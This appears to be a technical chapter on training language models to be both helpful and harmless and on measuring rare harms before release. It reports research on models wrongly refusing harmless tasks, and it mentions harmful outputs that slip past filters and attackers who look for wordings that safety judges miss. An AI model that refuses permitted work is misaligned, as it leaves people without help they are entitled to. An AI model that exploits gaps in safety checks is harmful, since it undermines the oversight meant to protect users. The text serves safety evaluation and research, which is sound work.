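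Filtering out unsafe candidates before choosing the one with the highest reward can still return a harmful response that the filter missed, and the risk grows with N. Suppose the filter removes 95% of the harmful responses in the example and no safe ones. About 0.1% of the remaining candidates are harmful. If these still score highest, choosing from 16 remaining candidates returns a harmful answer 1.6% of the time, and choosing from 128 returns one 12% of the time. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) proves that a harmful selection becomes almost certain as N grows if the unsafe answers that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of rewards than the safe ones. This holds even if the filter's average error is tiny.

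The same paper shows that the risk stays bounded for any N if selection can move only a limited distance from the filtered distribution, although the unsafe answers that passed the filter may still have an advantage. Training for best-of-N adds to the danger because it makes high-reward answers more common and because the cost model used in training may miss the same unsafe answers as the filter. As with the reward model, the developer can retrain the cost model on human labels of the top-ranked answers.

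## Why the two goals interfere inside one model

On most prompts, the combined objective allows a policy to be safe and still give good answers. It can refuse a request for poison and write an excellent cake recipe. Conflicts come from requests whose most useful answer is also dangerous, and from the weights and scores that all prompts share.

### When the goals need not conflict

With the cost threshold $\eta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed, the combined objective is an average over prompts, apart from a constant:

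$$\mathbb{E}_X\Big[V_N(X) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+ \,\big|\, X\big]\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X)$ is the KL divergence on a single prompt. If the policy's distribution could be set independently for each prompt, the best policy would maximize the bracket for every prompt. When a prompt asks for a cake recipe and no recipe has a cost above the threshold, the last term is zero, and the best distribution for that prompt is the same with or without the harm limit.

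The limit links prompts only through $\lambda$. If dangerous requests become more common, $\lambda$ may rise. A higher $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious on prompts where some responses exceed the threshold, but doesn't change its answers to other prompts, such as requests for cake recipes.

A real model lacks this freedom because it uses the same weights for every prompt. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the best policy under a KL penalty for each prompt separately, but note that in practice one can only solve the problem on average over a set of prompts. A developer can estimate how much sharing weights hurts performance by training one specialist on harmless prompts and another on dangerous ones, then sending each test prompt to the right specialist. If the pair beats the single model on both tails, shared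 weights are probably causing the conflict. If it does no better, the cause is more likely to be the requests or the scores.

### How far the policy has to move

The KL penalty is rarely the obstacle. Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are harmful. The closest policy that never gives them keeps the other 98% in the same proportions, so each safe response becomes 1/0.98 times as likely. The divergence is then

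$$-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves that no policy limited to safe responses can be closer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves the same result for choosing one token at a time.

Imitating best-of-N moves the model much further from the original model. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence of best-of-N is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. Many earlier papers had given this bound as the exact value. The bound is nearly exact when every response is improbable, as with long answers. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the true value for N = 16 is within 0.005 nats of the bound. The bound is loose when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is.

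A policy can make both moves for little more than the price of one. For any policy $\pi$ that gives only safe responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{safe}}) - \ln 0.98$$

where $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the reference policy with its harmful responses removed. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) calls this relation a Pythagorean theorem. Choosing the best of 16 safe responses therefore costs at most 1.86 nats, about 1% more than the bound for best-of-16 alone.

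To remove harm, the policy has to move further from the reference policy on prompts where the reference almost always complies. If only 1% of the reference's responses are safe, the policy has to move 4.6 nats. But if 2% of prompts are like this and the rest are already safe, the average over prompts is only 0.09 nats. A developer who suspects that the penalty on this movement is making the two goals interfere can lower $\beta$ and see whether both tails improve.

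### When the most useful answer is also the most dangerous

Some requests create a conflict that no training method can remove. For example, a person who asks which medicines are dangerous to combine may be caring for a relative or may want to hurt someone. If the input is the same in both cases, the model has to give both people the same distribution of answers, and the clearest answer helps the person who intends harm as well as the caregiver.

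Chat models often refuse different prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared refusals by 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, and every pair differed on at least 115 prompts.

A developer can find such requests before training by sampling 64 responses to a prompt from the reference policy and comparing the highest reward overall with the highest reward among responses below the cost threshold. If these are 3.2 and 3.0, the prompt has a good safe answer. If they are 3.2 and 1.1, the two goals conflict on that prompt, at least among the answers the reference policy can generate. The developer can then add a sentence to the prompt that makes the user's purpose clear and have people judge the answers again. If the judges now find the useful answer acceptable, the conflict came from missing information, and the best response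 may be to ask what the user needs.

### Caution that spreads to harmless requests

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines whether a model's mistaken refusals come from the same internal mechanism as its correct ones. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about how to make a toxic gas.

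Researchers computed one direction in activation space for correct refusals and another for mistaken ones, each by subtracting the model's average internal activations on answered prompts from those on refused prompts. The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. They then tried to reduce refusals by removing the direction for correct refusals and, separately, by steering the model along a different path for each task.

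| | Before | Shared direction removed | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Refusals of harmless tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |

Reducing refusals in general removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. Task-specific steering eliminated the mistaken refusals, but it also cut the correct ones by more than half. Maskey and colleagues conclude that mistaken refusals work differently in each task. All 48 mistaken refusals in their main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, though they report a similar pattern in a larger set of twelve tasks.

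A developer can test whether caution has spread from dangerous prompts to harmless ones by grouping the harmless prompts according to how closely they resemble the dangerous prompts used in training. If refusals rise and the best answers get worse mainly in the most similar group, caution has spread. A similar loss in every group suggests a different cause, such as damage to the model's general abilities.

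### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model might recognize a request as harmless and still refuse it, rather than mistaking it for a harmful one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a model's activations. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmless requests that the model would refuse resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply starts, they resembled those for other refused requests.

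They also changed the activations directly. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the direction for harmfulness changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the direction for refusal generally left the answer at no. The model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse therefore seem to be partly separate.

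Mishra and colleagues tested this on their 15 models with a stricter method, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. A signal that depended only on the prompt could not match both decisions, so it would score 0 on their test. The harm signal scored 0.04 at the end of the request, and the same measurement scored 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a refusal scored 0.45. The harm signal was least separate from refusal on harmless prompts, where in six of the models it still partly followed the model's mistaken refusals.

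This is encouraging for a developer who wants fewer refusals without more harm, because a model could learn to answer requests it already recognizes as harmless. But that recognition is unreliable. Mishra and colleagues reworded harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look alarming. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector based on the harm signal caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. Even a simple word-count classifier ranked the requests better. A policy that relied on the harm signal to decide when to help would probably give more harmful answers to disguised requests.

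### Rewarding variety and punishing it

Training for the best of several answers encourages variety, while training against the worst answers discourages it. Suppose reward and cost both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the mean reward is 2 and the mean cost is −4. If training makes the policy more varied and doubles both standard deviations, both tails move:

| Standard deviation | Expected best reward of 16 | Mean cost of the worst 1% |
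|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 5.53 | +1.33 |

The best answers improve by 1.76 points, while the worst 1% go from safe to harmful on average. The goals conflict here only because reward and cost became more variable together. Reward can vary without cost, since ten ways to write a sorting function may differ widely in speed without any of them being dangerous.

To check for this conflict, a developer can measure the standard deviations of reward and cost across responses to each prompt, before and after best-of-N training. If only the reward becomes more variable, the extra variety is harmless. If the cost does too, the tail penalty will probably remove some of the variety that the best-of-N term creates. Sampling the reference policy at a higher temperature gives an early indication of how closely variation in reward and cost are linked.

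### Reward models that mix the two signals

If a single reward model scores both helpfulness and harmlessness, the goals can interfere before the policy starts training. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's comparison data. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds for each combination.

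The models then chose between better and worse responses on three benchmarks. The last two columns show results on XSTest, which includes unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look unsafe. The first two columns are unweighted averages of the paper's results for individual tasks, and the harmlessness average includes XSTest.

| Training data | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
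|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 51% | 31% | 12% | 91% |
| Harmlessness | 44% | 71% | 99% | 6% |
| Both | 50% | 61% | 86% | 64% |

Compared with the specialist models, the mixed models lost about 1 point on helpfulness tasks and 10 on harmlessness tasks. Some losses were much larger. On a set of dangerous requests, the harmlessness specialists scored the refusal higher 96% of the time, and the mixed models only 42%. Training a policy on such scores would do little to discourage some of the worst answers.

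Yet the mixed models were much better at telling when to refuse. Averaged over the two XSTest columns, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 51% and 52% for the specialists. Each specialist tended either to answer or to refuse, while training on both datasets taught the mixed models to distinguish some of the cases.

Tanwar and Atanasova summarize the losses as behavioral retention, the share of choices that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one specialist got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.96 on ordinary instruction-following to 0.24 on tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful.

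These numbers overstate the interference. When one specialist nearly always prefers the answer and the other nearly always prefers the refusal, one or the other is right on almost every question, so retention is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. A mixed model could therefore score low without having forgotten any skill that either specialist had.

To look for the cause inside the models, they also identified the 10% of neurons in each specialist with the highest average activation on its kind of data. Among neurons in either specialist's set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Zeroing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons linked to only one goal changed accuracy by about a point or less.

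To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova replaced these neurons' activations in a mixed model with those from the helpfulness model, then repeated this with the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had any effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones, so the activations from the two models pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, which shows no consistent opposition.

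These reward models are small and do not generate text. Bai and colleagues found that the trade-off shrank in larger reward models, so the effect may be weaker at the sizes developers use. Developers can check their own reward model by training a separate helpfulness model and comparing the two on harmless prompts. If the mixed model ranks a refusal above a good answer and the helpfulness model does not, the harmlessness data is distorting the score. Separate reward and cost models, as in Safe RLHF, avoid this problem, but the policy still has to learn both goals.

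Safety and helpfulness also rely on some of the same neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate versions of three 7-billion-parameter models for safety and for helpfulness. They found about 15,000 neurons important for both, then copied those neurons' activations from one version into the other while the receiving version wrote its answers.

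| Model | Helpful version's activations in the safe one: cost, reward | Safe version's activations in the helpful one: cost, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | +9.7, +9.3 | −12.9, −3.5 |
| Mistral | +7.4, +7.3 | −11.9, −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8, +2.1 | −8.3, −2.9 |

The two goals seem to need different activations in the same neurons. But Chen, Wang and colleagues measured reward and cost on prompts meant to provoke harm, where complying often raises both. Their experiment does not show whether the two goals also conflict in these neurons on ordinary questions.

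### When the gradients point in opposite directions

Sharing neurons matters during training if improving the two goals requires opposite changes to the same weights. A developer can check this by calculating the gradient for each goal, the small change in weights that improves it fastest, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is negative, a small step along one gradient makes the other goal worse.

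The two goals do not always conflict. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients for a user's task and for safety when the task data was clean, so the two were almost unrelated. They began to conflict as the share of harmful examples grew. To test for conflict between the two tails, the developer should compare the best-of-N and excess-cost gradients, because the gradients for the averages could align even if these do not. Separate tests on harmless, borderline and dangerous prompts are better than one combined test, because averaging can hide a conflict on one kind. A noisy tail estimate pushes the cosine toward zero, so each test needs many batches.

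Suppose a model has only two weights. The helpfulness gradient is (3, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1), so their cosine is −0.71. A small step along their sum, (2, 1), improves helpfulness at a rate of 6 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 1. Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other. Applying it to the helpfulness gradient gives (1.5, 1.5). A small step along the new sum, (0.5, 2.5), improves helpfulness at a rate of 1.5 and harmlessness at a rate of 2.

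*NeuronGuard* (2026) randomly chooses which gradient to correct, so that the correction doesn't always favor the same goal. If it corrected the harmlessness gradient in this example, the sum would be (3, 1), which worsens harmlessness at a rate of 2 and is worse than making no correction. A developer who mainly wants to keep the worst answers mild should always correct the helpfulness gradient.

Other methods restrict safety training to protect the model's general abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as the drop in general test scores after safety training. It limits this drop by choosing updates that, to a first approximation, leave the loss on reference data unchanged. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the weights only in ways that do not affect the model's internal representations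 of general tasks. It reports better safety than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven general ones. But a model can keep its average scores while its answers become less varied, so these methods may not protect the best of N answers.

Weights that affect only safety are harder to find. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and reduced mathematical ability less. This is consistent with the benchmark results above, because a model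 can have directions that general tasks don't depend on without having any that only safety depends on.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method for balancing opposing gradients. RACO calculates a DPO gradient for each goal and averages them using weights that the developer chooses. It then looks within a set distance of that average for a better direction, one that favors whichever goal would improve least. In the two-weight example, weighting the goals equally gives an average of (1, 0.5), which still makes harmlessness worse. If the correction can be up to 40% as long as the average, the new direction is (0.68, 0.82). Helpfulness then improves at a rate of 2.05 instead of 3, and harmlessness improves at a rate of 0.13 instead of getting worse.

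The correction can give too much influence to a goal that the developer considers less important. RACO therefore caps each gradient's coefficient in the correction at the developer's weight for that goal. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the correction uses coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7. The cap reduces the harmlessness coefficient to 0.2, so its share of the total falls from 70% to 40%.

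Chen, Li and colleagues first tested RACO on summaries that had to be both good and short. In 60% of the training pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so the goals conflicted. When one goal was given more weight, the other methods generally improved that goal and worsened the second, while RACO improved both.

Chen, Li and colleagues then trained four models with 4 billion parameters each for helpfulness and harmlessness. RACO generally reached a better balance of average scores than two other methods. GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won more than half the time in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With helpfulness weights of 0.2 and 0.5, it won less than half the time in six of 16 comparisons. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, so a result within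 about 11 points of 50% could be chance. The researchers attribute the weaker results to RACO giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness when harmlessness had a high weight. A developer trying to limit the worst harms might not want that trade.

RACO's training provably approaches points where no small change to the model's weights improves both goals. The gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is also zero at those points, so plain weighted training could stop there too. RACO may reach a better one of these points or reach one faster, but it cannot remove a conflict that comes from the requests themselves.

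## Measuring both tails before release

Scores from training are weak evidence that a model meets both goals, because the model has had thousands of chances to adapt to those prompts and scoring models. The developer needs new prompts and, where possible, different judges. All measurements should come from the same checkpoint (one saved set of weights) and use the same sampling settings. Otherwise, the developer could report harm results from one checkpoint and helpfulness results from another, a combination that neither checkpoint achieves.

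| Measure | Prompts | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Random sample of expected traffic | Confidence interval |
| CVaR of cost | Expected traffic and, separately, attempts to provoke harm | Tail share, interval, and whether the tail is pooled or per prompt |
| Mean reward | Harmless requests | Interval, and human ratings of a subset |
| Best-of-N reward | The same harmless requests | N, responses per prompt, and how the product selects an answer |
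| Over-refusal | Harmless requests, both ordinary and alarming-looking | Number of refusals and number of prompts |

Exact counts of harmful responses are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But the model had written five responses to each prompt, so we don't know what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

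### How many samples a clean result needs

If harmful responses occur at a rate $p$, then $n$ independent responses contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean samples that rules out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a test needs 2,995 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. For a rate of 1 in 100 it needs 299, and for 1 in 100,000 about 300,000. Many public tests are much smaller. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass it without a failure 59% of the time.

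A test that allows for some failures needs more samples. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 4,740 samples if one fails and about 6,290 if two fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement learning policies, shows the same pattern for a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting that standard takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

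The developer has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose a model fails exactly 1 time in 1,000. It has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 2,995 samples. If the developer extends the test to 4,740 samples whenever one failure appears, and passes the model if there are no more, its total chance of passing rises to about 7.6%. Testing many checkpoints increases the chance of a wrong pass even more. If 20 checkpoints all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes the 2,995-sample test is 64%, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on fresh prompts.

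Comparing two models takes more samples than bounding one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in harm from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The same formula gives about 37,000 for a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%.

These numbers assume independent samples, but responses to the same prompt or to similar prompts tend to fail together. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is roughly

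$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a test samples 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 responses give about as much information as 770 independent ones. If one prompt in 1,000 always gets a harmful response and the rest never do, this test misses the problem 90% of the time. Sampling one response to each of 3,000 prompts would miss it only 5% of the time.

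A low rate of known harms is also weak evidence about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. They tried the method on real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

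### Why CVaR needs more samples than the mean

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the equivalent for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max(C, q)\big)}{n}}$$

where $q$ is the quantile at which the tail begins. Replacing every cost below $q$ with $q$ removes most of the variation, but dividing by $\alpha$ more than makes up for it. If costs follow a normal distribution and $\alpha$ is 1%, the error is 4.6 times that of the mean, so CVaR needs about 21 times as many samples for the same precision. At 0.1% it needs about 144 times as many.

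Sample estimates of CVaR are also too low on average. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as a minimum over thresholds, and choosing the threshold that gives the lowest value in a finite sample biases the estimate downward. Policy A, with a cost of 6 in 1% of responses and −4 in the rest, has a true CVaR of 6 at 1%. If a sample of 1,000 contains seven failures, its worst ten responses average 3. If it contains 13, they average 6, which is no higher than the true value. The average estimate is about 4.8 with 1,000 responses and 5.6 with 10,000.

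A correction can account for a catastrophe missing from the sample only if harm has a maximum. Li, Hays and colleagues point out that if harm is unlimited, an event too rare to detect can make expected harm arbitrarily large. If harm has a maximum, the clean-sample rule puts a bound on the average. For example, if harm is scored from 0 for harmless responses to 10 for the worst possible, 3,000 clean responses give 95% confidence that the mean score is at most 0.01, so the worst 1% average at most 1.

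### Measuring the best answers and the refusals

To estimate best-of-16, a developer could sample 16 responses to each prompt and record the highest reward, but the result would be noisy. A better method samples a larger pool of $K$ responses and averages the highest reward over every possible group of N. Sorting the rewards from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(K)}$, makes this easy:

$$\widehat{V}_N = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{N}} \sum_{i=N}^{K} \binom{i-1}{N-1}\, r_{(i)}$$

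The binomial coefficient in the sum counts the groups in which $r_{(i)}$ is the highest reward. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimate is unbiased, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues use it in their evaluations. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and N = 2, the formula gives $(1 + 4 + 9)/6 = 2.33$. Drawing pairs with replacement would give 2.13, which is too low because some pairs would contain the same answer twice. The developer should apply the formula to each prompt separately, average over prompts, and compute the interval by resampling whole prompts.

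A noisy judge creates another bias. If 16 answers are equally good and a judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be 1.77 above the true quality on average. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how to avoid this by scoring each answer several times, choosing the winner with some of the scores and evaluating it with the rest. The resulting estimate is less precise: in the worst case, using four times as many scores only halves the squared error, whereas a method that allowed some bias could cut it to a quarter. Fresh scores also don't correct a judge's consistent errors, such as overrating flattery, so people or a different judge should evaluate the winners.

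A developer can measure over-refusal with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. If a model refuses none of them, its refusal rate on such prompts is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. If it refuses 25, the rate is 10%, give or take about 4 points. Refusals of ordinary requests are much rarer, so measuring them takes larger tests. Claude Opus 4.5's rate is 0.23%, and a developer would need about 16,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate. Counting refusals also misses watered-down answers, but the reward and human ratings on the same prompts should reveal them.

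### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful answer, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They mix some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, so that every answer the original could give remains possible. They then reweight the sampled answers to match how often the original model would write them. This lets them estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

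For one request about belittling someone, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for one of 25 innocent rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a rate of 5 in a trillion.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sampled from the original model instead of building an altered one, and kept shifting effort toward partly written answers that seemed likely to become harmful. Estimates of rare events can still be badly wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested estimation methods on small models, using events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no examples and returned zero, while another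 tended to estimate too high. For a safety test, an overestimate is usually the better error, because a zero can be mistaken for proof of safety.

Finding realistic examples of rare behavior is also hard. On *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples until it has some examples, then fine-tunes the model on them.

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. They estimate the probability of harm for each test prompt and fit a curve to the ten riskiest prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the curve is

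$$-\ln Q(n) = A\, n^{-c}$$

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harm, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. When $n$ grows tenfold, the left side falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases lower it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast chance of harm is 0.2% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

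Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

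Extrapolation assumes that the curve continues beyond the data. If a phrase that appears in one prompt in 50,000 switches the model into different behavior, a test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. The forecast also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. The experiments didn't test this assumption, because they changed only the number of prompts.

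OpenAI tries to make test prompts realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI also reports that outside evaluators can make surprisingly accurate predictions with WildChat, a public set of conversations. Replaying past traffic works especially well for measuring mean cost and over-refusal, but it can't include attacks that people haven't invented yet.

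### Conformal tail risk control

The method of Chen, Shen and colleagues limits the harm that reaches users without changing the model. It uses people's ratings to calibrate a single cutoff on a machine's harm score. The product can show a response only if its score is below the cutoff.

1. Draw prompts at random from the expected traffic.
2. Generate a set of candidate responses to each prompt, removing poor and near-duplicate ones.
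3. Have people rate the harm of every candidate. A refusal counts as zero.
4. For each possible cutoff, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
5. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
6. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper bound is within the limit, provided that every lower cutoff also passes.
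7. In use, sample until a response scores below the cutoff, or decline to answer.

With 95% confidence, the CVaR of human-rated harm is then within the limit. This guarantee holds without assumptions about the model or the machine score, because a poor machine score leads to a stricter cutoff. Since step 4 uses the worst remaining candidate, the product can return any of the remaining candidates, including the one with the highest reward. The method therefore suits best-of-N selection, as long as N is no larger than the number of candidates used in calibration.

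Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on text completions from Llama 2 7B. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and kept at most 32 candidates per prompt. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. They used the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data as the machine score. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. With human raters, the 6,000 calibration prompts could require up to 192,000 ratings.

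On average, the method kept CVaR within the limit for tail shares of 50%, 25% and 10%, with limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1. The product sampled fewer responses before finding an acceptable one when the machine score matched the "human" one more closely.

These tails are much larger than the worst 1%, and the guarantee is exact only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. The paper also tests two stricter versions that hold for any sample size. The simpler one allows every quantile to be off by a fixed margin, about 1.75 percentage points with 6,000 prompts. It therefore assigns the maximum possible harm to more than a sixth of a 10% tail and to all of a 1% tail. A developer would need over 18,000 prompts for the bound on a 1% tail to be informative.

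A product can also meet any limit by declining to answer, so the developer should measure over-refusal and best-of-N reward with the cutoff in place.

### When users or attackers change the prompts

The guarantee covers only prompts from the same distribution as the calibration set. Suppose 0.5% of prompts still get a response with a harm rating of 0.8 with the cutoff in place, and the rest get 0. The worst 1% of responses then have an average rating of 0.4. If the prompts that get harmful responses become twice as common, that average rises to 0.8, although neither the model nor the cutoff has changed. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same limitation.

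The developer can correct for a known shift with importance weights, as in training. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their bound this way, but this requires knowing how much more common each task is in deployment, and that ratio must have a maximum.

Attackers break both conditions. They look for wordings that the test didn't include, which weighting can't correct for. They also look for responses that the machine scores as safe but people would rate as harmful. Such responses may be too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the cutoff much, but an attacker who finds a prompt that produces them can use it repeatedly.

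Kaur compared the prompts in two common safety tests with real user questions. The average similarity was about 0.18 between test prompts, but only about 0.06 between test prompts and user questions. The tests may still be good tests of attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary questions. Because of this gap, the developer should report results for ordinary traffic and for attacks separately, and repeat the calibration as the traffic changes.

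### When the judge is wrong

More samples reduce random error, but they can't correct a judge's mistakes. Suppose 1% of responses are severe, with a harm score of 10, and the rest score 0. The CVaR at 1% is 10. If the judge gives one in ten severe responses a 0, the estimate will converge to 9 as the sample grows. The error is larger if the judge misses the worst cases. If nine-tenths of the tail scores 2 and one-tenth scores 50, the true CVaR is 6.8, but a judge that gives the second group a 0 will put it at 1.8.

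False alarms cause the opposite error. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

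If the true harm rate is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it flags 1.09% of responses, and only about one flag in 12 is correct. The formula for correcting the judge's errors recovers the 0.1%, but if the developer believes the specificity is 98.9%, the corrected rate is negative. The developer would need about 50,000 human-labeled harmless responses just to reduce the corrected rate's standard error to half the harm rate.

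For rare harms, it takes less work to have people check every flagged response, which removes the false alarms. The developer can estimate how many harmful responses the judge misses by testing it on known ones. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%.

People can also check a random sample of the judge's decisions. In Li, Hays and colleagues' coding experiment, this reduced trusted labels from 3,045 to 896, but sessions rose to 8,943.

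A correction is reliable only if it uses accurate error rates for the judge. Lee and colleagues' formula still works if harmful responses become more or less common, as long as those error rates stay the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that they can depend on what the judge reads, so a developer cannot assume that error rates measured on one agent apply to another. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within authorized limits, reports both raw and corrected rates and uses the corrected ones to check how much judge error could matter.

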